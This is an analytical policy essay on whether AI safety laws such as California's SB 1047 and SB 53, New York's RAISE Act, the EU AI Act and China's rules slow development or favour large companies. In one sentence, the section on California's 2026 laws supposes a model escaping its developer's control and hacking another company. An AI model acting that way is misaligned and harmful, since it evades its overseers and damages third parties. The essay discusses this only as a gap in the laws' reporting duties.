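Approval requirements can slow innovation. Until 2016, American businesses generally needed individual permission from the Federal Aviation Administration to fly drones. Amazon told a Senate hearing in 2015 that the agency had taken so long to approve one of its test drones that the design was already obsolete, and that the company was testing newer ones abroad. Zipline, a Californian company, began delivering blood by drone in Rwanda in 2016, years before it could run a similar service in the United States.

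But those delays held back drone deliveries, and DJI, the Chinese company that came to lead the industry, made its name selling camera drones to consumers. Congress had largely exempted hobby flying from new FAA rules in 2012, the year before DJI launched its first big success, the Phantom. An American company could have sold a rival to the same hobbyists without waiting for the FAA to approve the design. The restrictions on commercial flying also applied to every drone, wherever it was made, so DJI won most of the American market under the same rules as its American competitors.

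Manufacturing explains more of DJI's lead over its American rivals than regulation does. DJI was based in Shenzhen, close to the world's best suppliers of small electronics, and repeatedly cut its prices. Its main American rival, 3D Robotics, had trouble with parts for its Solo drone and could not match those prices. The camera maker GoPro had to recall its Karma drone in 2016 because some lost power in flight. When GoPro left the business in 2018, it blamed thin profits, fierce competition, and hostile regulation in the United States and Europe. So regulation probably made a difficult market somewhat worse.

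Thierer's example about blood is out of date. Since 2019, UPS and its partner Matternet have flown medical samples, including blood, for a hospital in North Carolina with the FAA's approval. Such services did grow slowly, because flights beyond the operator's sight still needed special permission.

The rules for simpler flights were much easier to meet. In 2016 the FAA published general conditions for small commercial drones, which required operators to stay below 400 feet, keep the drone in sight and pass a written test. They didn't need approval for each drone or each ordinary flight, and by 2025 the agency had certified more than 400,000 pilots. The FAA held back the flights it judged case by case and let the others spread, even though the technology was the same. This contrast is the strongest lesson from drones for AI, and it supports using published conditions rather than individual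 permission.

Drones are a poor guide to the dangers of advanced AI, however. People understand how a small drone fails, and a crash usually damages one roof or injures one person. Regulators could therefore relax the rules and learn from accidents, which would be much riskier with a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

Thierer warns that American law does not govern Chinese AI systems. But it can govern those that Chinese companies sell in the United States, just as the FAA's rules covered DJI's drones there. Abroad, an American developer could still face rivals that had skipped the tests, and a long delay would hurt it more there than at home.

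## Have the AI safety laws already in force slowed development?

AI safety laws have been in force only a short time, and so far there is no sign that they have slowed development much. They are imperfect evidence of how a rule requiring basic testing and a working emergency stop would affect development, because no American or European law yet requires both. California's governor vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have done so.

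### California's vetoed shutdown duty

The bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a developer would have had to:

1. build the ability to shut the model down promptly, and write a safety plan stating when it would do so, before training began
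2. test whether the model could cause or enable a catastrophe before releasing it or putting it to work inside the company, and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them
3. hold the model back if the risk was unreasonable
4. hire an outside auditor every year
5. report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

A "full shutdown" meant stopping the model's training and every copy under the developer's control. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would also have needed a way to cut off customers who used them for such models. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones.

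A rule with only the testing and shutdown duties would have been minimal. The ban on risky releases, the audits and the duties on owners of computing clusters went well beyond that.

Some opponents feared that the bill would jeopardize open-weight models. Rob Sherman, a vice president at Meta, made this argument in a letter to lawmakers and added that the bill would rely on "standards that do not exist", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The final bill's shutdown duty did not apply to copies outside the developer's control, but the developer still had to judge in advance whether copies modified by others would pose an unreasonable risk. Meta could not supervise everyone who downloaded its weights, so it might have decided not to publish its most capable models. Sherman was also right that standards were missing, since the federal government was still writing its guidance.

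Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost. He argued that a small specialized model could be just as dangerous, while a large one would face strict standards even for basic tasks. He rejected waiting for a catastrophe before acting and did not mention the shutdown duty. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi replied that the required safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, publishing it and following it.

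That is close to SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and limited its main duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It therefore targets large models even more narrowly than SB 1047 did, which suggests that the focus on size was not the decisive objection. SB 53 left out SB 1047's shutdown duty, ban on risky releases and compulsory audits. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

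The shutdown duty does not reappear in the newer frontier-AI bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. Experts told CSIS that even strong supporters of AI safety in Europe would have found SB 1047 too burdensome at the time.

### What the law requires in December 2026

SB 53 is the only one of the three state frontier-AI laws whose duties already apply. The table shows the legal status as of December 5, 2026.

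| Law | Status | Testing | Stopping | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Developer follows its own published safety plan and summarizes its risk assessments at release | No shutdown duty | Serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York: RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Much the same as California | No shutdown duty | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
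| Illinois: SB 315 | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027, but the safety-plan and audit duties start in 2028 | Much the same as California, plus a yearly outside audit | No shutdown duty | 72 hours in the engrossed bill, an earlier text than the one the governor signed |
| European Union: AI Act | Duties since August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 | Developer evaluates the model and reduces serious risks | The European Commission can require a company to withdraw a model from the EU market | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
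| South Korea: AI Basic Act | In force since January 22, 2026, with a grace period of at least a year for fines | Developer identifies, assesses and reduces risks throughout the model's life | The science ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation | Developer sends the ministry the results of its risk work |
| China: interim measures on generative AI | In force since August 15, 2023 | Provider passes a security assessment before offering certain services to the public | The regulator can suspend a service | Provider reports illegal content |

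SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and then to follow it, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law does not list any tests that the developer must run. A company that commits in its plan to a biological-weapons test before each release would break the law by skipping the test, but a company that commits only to a brief review can comply by doing just that review.

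The first public dispute under SB 53 was about such a promise. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards its plan required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and argued that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods. A company can avoid such disputes by promising less, which is a weakness of letting developers write their own rules.

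The penalties are small for the companies concerned. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much every ten or eleven minutes. New York's and Illinois's laws raise the limit to $3 million after a first violation. The EU can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, so the same company could owe $1.5 billion.

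New York's law started out much stricter. One version barred developers from releasing high-risk models, and the bill as introduced required outside audits. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after the legislature agreed to change it. She complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed on March 27, 2026 brought most of the wording into line with California's. They also created an office to supervise developers, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers must register with the office and help pay for it.

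Illinois restored the outside audit with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other and bans payment that depends on the audit's result. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its plan and the law. The auditor doesn't have to test the model, so the audit could reveal a skipped test but not necessarily a badly designed one.

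California has since moved in the same direction. In September 2026, Newsom signed one law that sets up a framework for independent audits and another that creates a register of AI auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The same month, he asked state agencies how to require a kill switch, outside evaluators and wider incident reporting. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out that SB 53's reporting duty is narrow. A developer may not have to report that its model escaped its control and hacked another company if nobody was hurt.

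The EU's rules are broader than any of the state laws. The strictest duties normally start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, but officials can apply them to smaller models. Developers must consider dangers such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. South Korea's safety duties start at 10^26 operations, but its maximum fine is only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

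### Delays, complaints and departures

SB 53 does not require a waiting period. A developer can publish its report when it releases the model, and the technical document that leading companies already publish with a new model can serve as the report. If the assessment is finished by then, the law adds no delay.

The best-known American delays of 2026 came from federal action and a company's own decision, not from the safety laws already in force. The federal government held up the general release of GPT-5.6 and used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In April, Anthropic had chosen to give an earlier Mythos model only to selected organizations because the model was good at finding software flaws. CSIS notes that no authority could have forced the company to do so.

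Europeans have waited for some AI products, but mostly because of privacy and competition law. Google kept its Bard chatbot out of the EU for about two months in 2023 while it answered questions from the Irish privacy regulator. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU during a dispute about training on Europeans' data, and Apple delayed its AI features there, blaming a competition law. People elsewhere could already use these products, so the delays did not stop companies from developing them.

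Companies have complained about the AI Act's own safety duties. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice in July 2025, arguing that it went further than the act, though Meta is still bound by the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Companies particularly disliked the code's requirement for outside evaluation. The final version waives that requirement for models similar to ones already considered safe and for developers that cannot find a suitable evaluator, according to CSIS.

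American developers have become more willing to accept safety duties. OpenAI had concerns about SB 53, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). But Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the stricter Illinois bill, while the Chamber of Progress, a trade group, called its audit duty "all liability and no standards". Companies rarely support a law they expect to slow them seriously, unless they think it will hurt their rivals more.

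OpenAI warned in 2024 that SB 1047 would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, but the bill was vetoed, so nobody could test this prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco under SB 53. That is weak evidence that the law is a light burden, because to escape it they would have to stop serving Californians as well as move. New York's act likewise applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three states' laws have in effect created a national standard, since developers will offer their models in all three.

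The laws do not seem to have deterred investors either. Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly under SB 53, and the company then prepared to go public. Strong demand could easily hide a modest compliance cost, though.

### Progress since the laws took effect

AI has advanced very quickly under these laws. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The EU's duties applied throughout those 13 months, and SB 53 applied for the last ten.

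METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in autumn 2026 as a year earlier, before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic could hardly have doubled its pace if the law had been a serious obstacle. But AI was doing much more of the company's research by then, which could have hidden a small slowdown.

An example with invented numbers shows how easily a small slowdown could go unnoticed. Suppose AI ability, on some measure, would double every six months without a law, and the law makes development 5% slower. Over 11 months, ability would grow as follows:

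- without the law: 2^(11/6) ≈ 3.6 times
- with the law: 2^(0.95 × 11/6) ≈ 3.3 times

The law would have delayed developers by about 17 days. A delay that short would not be visible on a graph of test scores, because companies release models at irregular intervals and a single new training method can have a much larger effect. If the law had halved the speed of development, ability would have grown only 1.9 times. Rapid progress is therefore good evidence that the law did not slow development drastically, though it could still have slowed it slightly.

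A proper comparison would need a similar group of developers that the laws do not affect, and there isn't one. Every leading American developer serves customers in California. Smaller developers are exempt from most of SB 53's duties, but they have less money and fewer chips. Chinese developers work under different rules and have a different supply of hardware.

SB 53 may also have changed too little to have a measurable effect. California's legislature stated in the law that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and the New York State Senate bill *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) used nearly the same words. For those companies, the law mainly turned existing promises into legal duties. It also may not cover many models. According to CSIS, as of May 2026 Epoch AI had estimated that only three models exceeded 10^26 operations: Grok 3, Grok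 4 and GPT-4.5. Developers often keep their computing figures secret, so the true number could be higher.

Before passing these laws, legislators removed the duties that companies most disliked, including the shutdown duty and, in California and New York, compulsory audits. Evidence that the remaining duties are harmless therefore can't show that the removed ones would have been harmless too. It does show that lawmakers can regulate frontier AI without the damage some critics expect from almost any rule.

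Much of the evidence is still to come. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge SB 53, which had been in force for about a month. The New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect, and the EU has been able to fine developers only since August. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law's purpose as generating evidence for later policy. Starting in 2027, California's emergency services office must publish yearly summaries of serious incidents. These will help people judge risk, but to measure delay, researchers would need to know when each model finished training and when the developer could have released it without the law.

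AEI calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable argument for starting with disclosure. A minimal rule would go further by requiring testing even from a company whose safety plan promised little.

### Would an American rule hand the lead to China?

Opponents of American regulation often argue that it would slow American developers while Chinese ones moved ahead. This would happen only if the regulation slowed American companies substantially, and Chinese companies both avoided similar delays and had enough computing power to take advantage.

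China already requires something close to prior approval for many public chatbots. A company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under a 2024 technical standard for these assessments, companies had to check the answers to at least 1,000 test questions by hand, and at least 90% had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions.

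These rules have caused delays. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until the end of August. Approvals became common as companies and officials gained experience, and the regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. China has remained the closest rival to the United States even though its system is stricter in form than SB 53.

The Chinese rules are a poor comparison for an American safety test, however. The listed risks include subversion, discrimination and violations of privacy, and the tests are not designed to show whether a model can hack a power station. The rules also exempt research and any service not offered to the public in China. A Chinese developer could therefore publish a powerful model's weights abroad without having tested it for dangerous abilities. If an American law required such tests, American developers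 would face a burden that some Chinese rivals avoided.

Some Chinese experts want this to change. The World Internet Conference report, written mainly by Chinese institutes with contributors from companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent, recommends that developers test for dangerous abilities before deployment where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends that people keep the option of shutting a system down. These recommendations are not law, but they closely resemble a minimal rule.

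A shortage of computing power limits Chinese developers more than safety paperwork limits American ones. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, the leading American designer, and its best chips are less energy-efficient than Nvidia's. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Chinese companies could catch up through more efficient methods or better domestic chips, so the American advantage may not last.

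Suppose American developers are six months ahead of Chinese developers and both would otherwise advance at the same speed. If a rule made American development 5% slower, the lead would shrink by about 18 days a year and last ten years. If the rule made development 25% slower, the lead would disappear in two years. People who worry about China therefore have good reason to oppose heavy regulation, but much less reason to oppose a small testing duty.

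A safety rule could also help protect the American lead over China. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. If a Chinese group stole the weights of a leading American model, it could gain months of progress, far more than it would gain if testing delayed American developers by a few weeks.

Unlike slower research, a fixed review period would reduce a lead only once. If every American model waited 90 days before release while research continued, a six-month lead in products on the market would shrink to about three months and stay there. A duty like SB 53's, which lets a developer publish its report on the day of release, would barely change the lead.

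## Do even small safety rules favour the largest companies?

A safety rule that barely slows the industry as a whole could still hurt its smaller companies. Frazier (2025), in *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation*, warns that early rules can entrench the companies best able to comply with them and delay or shut out newcomers. The public may then miss out on inventions, because a dominant company has less reason to pursue technology that would disrupt its own business.

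### The same bill for every company

Suppose complying with a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year, whatever its size.

| Developer's annual revenue | Share of revenue spent on compliance |
|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% |
| $500 million | 1% |
| $5 billion | 0.1% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% |

Relative to revenue, the cost is 1,000 times as high for the smallest company as for the largest. The same amount would pay for about 14 engineers at $350,000 each. Going without them would seriously hurt a company with 100 employees but barely affect one with several thousand. A large developer would pay more in total because it releases more models, but even ten times the cost would be only 0.1% of its revenue.

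Wilson argues that testing costs too little to keep anyone out of the market, and that the barrier is the cost of training. A company that cannot find $5 million for tests cannot find several hundred million for a leading training run. Larger companies had already absorbed much of three start-ups, Inflection AI, Adept and Character AI, in deals that Wilson calls quasi-acquisitions. Frontier start-ups also rely more on investors' money than on sales. One that had raised $1 billion would spend 0.5% of it on a year's compliance, so the 10% in the table overstates the problem for most companies that a minimal rule would cover.

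Wilson's argument is weaker for a developer that trains cheaply. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, used about $5.6 million of computing time, not counting earlier research and experiments. Testing that cost $5 million would nearly have doubled that amount.

Thierer raises a different worry in Reason, that companies would aim for a "lowest common denominator" standard instead of competing on safety. This could hurt a small company that tests unusually well. If every model has met the same legal minimum, a cautious customer may stop asking whose tests were better and buy from a better-known company. Publishing the test results would help the careful small company stand out.

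### Queues, early access and private deals

A small company can also suffer more from waiting. For example, a start-up might have $40 million in the bank, spend $10 million a month and have nothing to sell until it releases its first model. If it waits three months for a government review to begin and another month for the review itself, it runs out of money on the day it gets its answer. A company with $50 billion in revenue would lose far more in sales over those four months, but it could keep selling its older models.

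Licences can do more damage than queues, because an official who may refuse a licence can keep a newcomer out permanently.

The government can also favour particular companies by choosing who gets a new model first. Under Trump's June order, officials and the developer together pick the trusted partners that may use a model before the public. If two security firms compete for the same customers and only one is a trusted partner, that firm gets a head start of several weeks. So the order could affect competition in industries that don't build AI.

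Case-by-case bargaining favours companies with lawyers, spare staff and contacts in Washington. While negotiating the return of its suspended models in June 2026, Anthropic could offer the government engineers and computing power for testing, which a start-up could hardly have matched. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Politico report that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation now considered his improvised crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed.

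In August, five Democratic senators urged Trump to work with Congress on a permanent testing law. According to Mint's *Trump accuses Congress of seeking to regulate AI industry ‘out of business’*, they objected to "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American models while Chinese models looked cheaper and more predictable to customers. A short published rule could therefore help small companies if the alternative is a series of private deals.

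### What Europe's data law did to small companies

Economists have closely studied how the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) affects competition. Since May 2018, it has required companies of almost any size that handle Europeans' personal data to protect it and to let people see, correct and delete it. Companies often also need a person's consent to use the data.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. When GDPR took effect, more than a third of the available apps disappeared and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%. The apps that disappeared probably mattered little, since developers could see how few people used an app before deciding whether to make it comply.

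The drop in new apps mattered more. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within about a year fell nearly as much as the total number launched. Developers cannot reliably predict which apps will succeed, so the law seems to have kept out future successes along with the failures. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the law would eventually lead to a 32% reduction in the value users got from apps beyond what they paid. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app.

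Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google probably caused much of the exit. Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store at the time, and more than 116,000 disappeared in one day, over a month before the law took effect. Apple's store had no comparable drop in its total number of apps.

Google's purge is a weaker explanation for the fall in new apps, because Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also halved on Apple's store. The decline began before the law took effect, which they attribute to developers preparing for it. But the law covered apps worldwide if they handled Europeans' data, so there was no good comparison group, and other causes could account for some of the 47.2% fall.

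Investment also fell after the GDPR took effect. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture-capital deals in the EU and the United States between January 2014 and April 2019. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) reports that the number of monthly EU deals fell by 26.1% relative to the American number. For companies up to three years old, the drop was 30.3%. A comparison with other countries gave similar results, so an American boom is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, a 2025 follow-up by Jin, Leccese and colleagues, found that American investors also became less likely to lead a group of investors in a European company or to finance one alone.

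These studies show that young companies were harmed, but they don't show that large ones gained. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied that question directly by examining the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. A week after the law took effect, the sites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of this effect had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising.

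GDPR is much more demanding than a minimal AI rule. It covered one-person app makers, and it restricted how they earned money as well as adding paperwork. In the German survey, 38% of developers who relied on advertising reported lower revenue. The percentages would therefore be far too high as a forecast for a minimal AI rule. The investment study is more useful for its suggestion that some investors held back when they could not tell what counted as compliance. A vague testing duty could deter a start-up's investors even if the tests themselves were cheap.

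### Would companies ask for rules that hurt them?

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek regulation, and that it mostly works for their benefit. A government can shut out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices, which a company cannot do on its own. Suppose a rule takes $10 a year from each of 100 million customers and gives it to five companies. Each company gains $200 million a year and can afford to lobby heavily for the rule, while each customer loses too little to bother writing to Congress. Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline to start up since the board was created in 1938.

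Sacks applied this theory to AI in September 2026, when he said Amodei's call for a slowdown smacked of "regulatory capture". According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Trump attacked the same call for the opposite reason, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that, if strongly implemented, would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

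If the rules would bankrupt the companies, as Trump predicts, then Sacks is wrong that the companies are protecting themselves by asking for them, and Stigler's theory cannot explain their request. Bankruptcy is conceivable under strict limits on the pace of development, which could hurt companies that have borrowed and invested in the expectation of rapid growth, but it is not plausible under a minimal rule. Even if a company with $50 billion in revenue lost $411 million in sales to a 30-day delay, that would be less than 1% of its revenue.

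Sacks's charge requires only a weaker assumption, because a rule can cost a large company money and still leave it better off. If the company spends $5 million complying with a rule that drives out a small rival, and the rival's customers then bring it $20 million in profit, it gains $15 million overall. Something like this may have happened with tobacco. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the 2009 law that let the FDA regulate cigarettes. Its competitors called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because its advertising restrictions would make it harder for them to win over Marlboro smokers.

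Capture is not inevitable, though. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 against the wishes of most of the big carriers, which Stigler's theory would not have predicted. A company may also want a rule so that its rivals have to test too. Sacks himself suggested another motive in September, the fear of enormous product-liability claims if a company's models enabled a serious cyberattack. A company with that fear might want a law mainly so that it could tell a court it had complied.

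The text of a proposal can help to tell these motives apart. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, puts its heaviest duties on the largest companies. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes three tiers:

- Every frontier developer reports on its new models and on serious safety incidents.
- A developer that has taken in over $50 million and put $1 billion or more into development within three years also publishes a safety plan and hires an auditor to check that it follows the plan.
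- A developer that has taken in over $5 billion and put $10 billion or more into development within three years also hires a government-licensed verifier, which judges every six months whether the plan is good enough.

A leading company trying to hold back newcomers would be unlikely to choose these rules, because they give smaller developers lighter duties. Well-funded newcomers benefit especially. King points out that a venture could spend more than $10 billion before selling anything and still avoid the top tier, because the bill places a company there only if it has both high spending and high revenue.

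Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's proposal carries more risk of capture. He has suggested an independent AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, in which companies would have a large say over safety reviews, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026). Industry engineers would understand the tests better than most officials do. But if the leading companies held most of the votes, they would decide how hard the tests are for their competitors.

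### Companies that publish their models

An emergency-stop rule can hurt a company because of its business model as well as its size. Developers can't switch off copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded, so a law requiring them to be able to shut down every copy would effectively ban open-weight models. It would also hurt the many small companies that adapt free models because they can't afford to train their own.

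The companies that sell access to closed models would benefit, because they compete with open-weight models that are often much cheaper. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which made investors less confident that the American lead would last, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Amodei has called for compulsory government safety reviews of open and closed models. Such reviews might help Anthropic compete with its cheaper rivals, but there is also a good safety reason for them, since a developer cannot withdraw a dangerous model after publishing the weights.

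The defenders of open-weight models have commercial interests too. 观察者网 reports that 25 companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, signed a letter urging policymakers not to restrict such models prematurely. Nvidia sells chips to people who run these models, and Hugging Face distributes them. Anthropic, Google and xAI did not sign. Very large companies are on both sides, so the dispute is not simply between large and small companies.

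The White House has so far favoured companies that release open-weight models. On August 4, officials told companies that the voluntary testing programme would not cover open-weight models, including Chinese ones. American open-weight models are also exempt, according to Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*. A company with a closed model may therefore give the government up to 30 days to review it while a rival releases an equally capable open-weight model without any review. This exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

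A fairer law would require the same tests of open-weight and closed developers, and would limit the emergency-stop duty to copies that a company runs itself. A cloud company hosting an open-weight model would then have to be able to stop its own copies, even though it had not trained the model. Open-weight developers could meet both duties, but they would still struggle if the law also required a model to pass a test of its safeguards, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to remove those safeguards.

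### Exempting small companies, and the reason to stay small

Lawmakers can remove most of the burden on small companies by exempting them. California's SB 53 and the AI Kill Switch Act exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from most or all of their requirements. For a company with at least that much revenue, a $5 million cost is no more than 1% of revenue, and the company in the table that would have paid 10% pays nothing.

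But an exemption gives a company a reason not to outgrow it. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied this problem in France, where labour law becomes much stricter once a firm has 50 employees. The firm must then create a works council with its own budget, set up a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. The share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees.

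Firms of that size might differ from others for unrelated reasons, so the economists also looked at what happened when demand grew in the countries a firm exported to. French firms generally responded by innovating more, but those just below the threshold responded much less. They apparently saw little point in inventing something that would make them large enough to face the stricter rules.

Aghion and colleagues use a model of the whole economy to estimate that the French rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce total innovation by 5.7%. That would lower annual economic growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The loss is confined to incremental patents. A firm with a radical idea seems to pursue it anyway, because success would take the firm far beyond 50 employees, where the extra cost matters less.

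That detail is encouraging for AI, since a start-up trying to build a frontier model usually hopes to become enormous. A rough calculation with invented numbers also suggests that a small duty would not hold companies back for long. Suppose the threshold is $500 million in revenue, compliance costs $5 million a year, and a company keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales. It needs $25 million in extra sales to cover the cost, so it would gain by staying below the threshold only if it otherwise expected revenue between $500 million and $525 million.

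A company that doubled its revenue every year would pass through that range in about 26 days. If compliance cost $50 million, the range would stretch to $750 million, and the company would take about seven months to get through it. Some companies might then deliberately delay a product. Others might sell themselves to a larger developer that already had a compliance department, in which case an exemption meant to protect small companies would have helped a large one buy a competitor.

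## How could a rule be kept narrow enough not to slow development?

A revenue exemption spares most small companies, but it does not determine which products a rule covers. Senator Paul asked in September whether doctors would need a kill switch for software that analyses prescriptions. Any sensible coverage threshold would exempt a medical company that trains its own small program for this. It is harder to decide whether the rule should cover a company that adapts someone else's frontier model to do the same job.

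The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Obernolte and Trahan, could accidentally cover a medical company that spent a few thousand dollars fine-tuning a very large open-weight model. Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a model to a particular job. The bill applies to anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original training and any later fine-tuning, so a literal reading could make the company a frontier developer. Its duties would be light, but it would need legal advice to know that. European Commission guidelines address this problem by generally treating a company that modifies a model as its developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation.

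### Operations or dollars

A law can measure a model by the number of operations that went into training it or by what those operations cost. Suppose an AI chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second. A budget of $100 million then buys:

- $100 million ÷ $2 = 50 million chip-hours
- 50 million × 3,600 = 1.8×10^11 chip-seconds
- 1.8×10^11 × 4×10^14 ≈ 7×10^25 operations

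At that price, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million. Both figures change as chips get cheaper.

| Cost of computing | What $100 million buys | What 10^26 operations cost |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 7×10^25 operations | $139 million |
| Half as much | 1.4×10^26 | $69 million |
| A quarter as much | 2.9×10^26 | $35 million |
| A tenth as much | 7.2×10^26 | $14 million |

As computing gets cheaper, a fixed dollar threshold exempts increasingly powerful models each year. A fixed threshold in computing operations covers more developers over time, and would eventually include a start-up with $14 million to spend.

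California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models above both a computing-operations threshold and a training-cost threshold. In the example, the operations threshold determines which models are covered until computing costs fall by 28%. After that, the cost threshold does, and the law gradually stops covering powerful models as computing gets cheaper. A law that covered models above either threshold would reach more small developers over time.

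*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay by two LawAI researchers, argues that SB 1047's $100 million threshold would have been obsolete within months. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on its cheaply trained V3. But lowering the dollar threshold would not have brought that model under the bill, because its size and training data imply about 3×10^24 training operations, a thirtieth of what SB 1047 required. DeepSeek had found a more efficient way to train, and neither a dollar threshold nor a compute threshold adjusts for that.

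### Regulating the company instead

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the companies that build AI models instead of measuring the models themselves. It argues that training computation is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, worked through a problem before answering and did better the longer it worked. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding, though OpenAI had probably trained it with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

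The operations are also hard to count. If a developer uses one model to write training data for another, a law must say whether the operations used to write that data count towards the second model's total. It must also say how to treat training runs that crash and restart, and models that keep learning after release. A company near the threshold would prefer the answers that kept it exempt, and regulators might have to audit its training records to determine whether the law applied.

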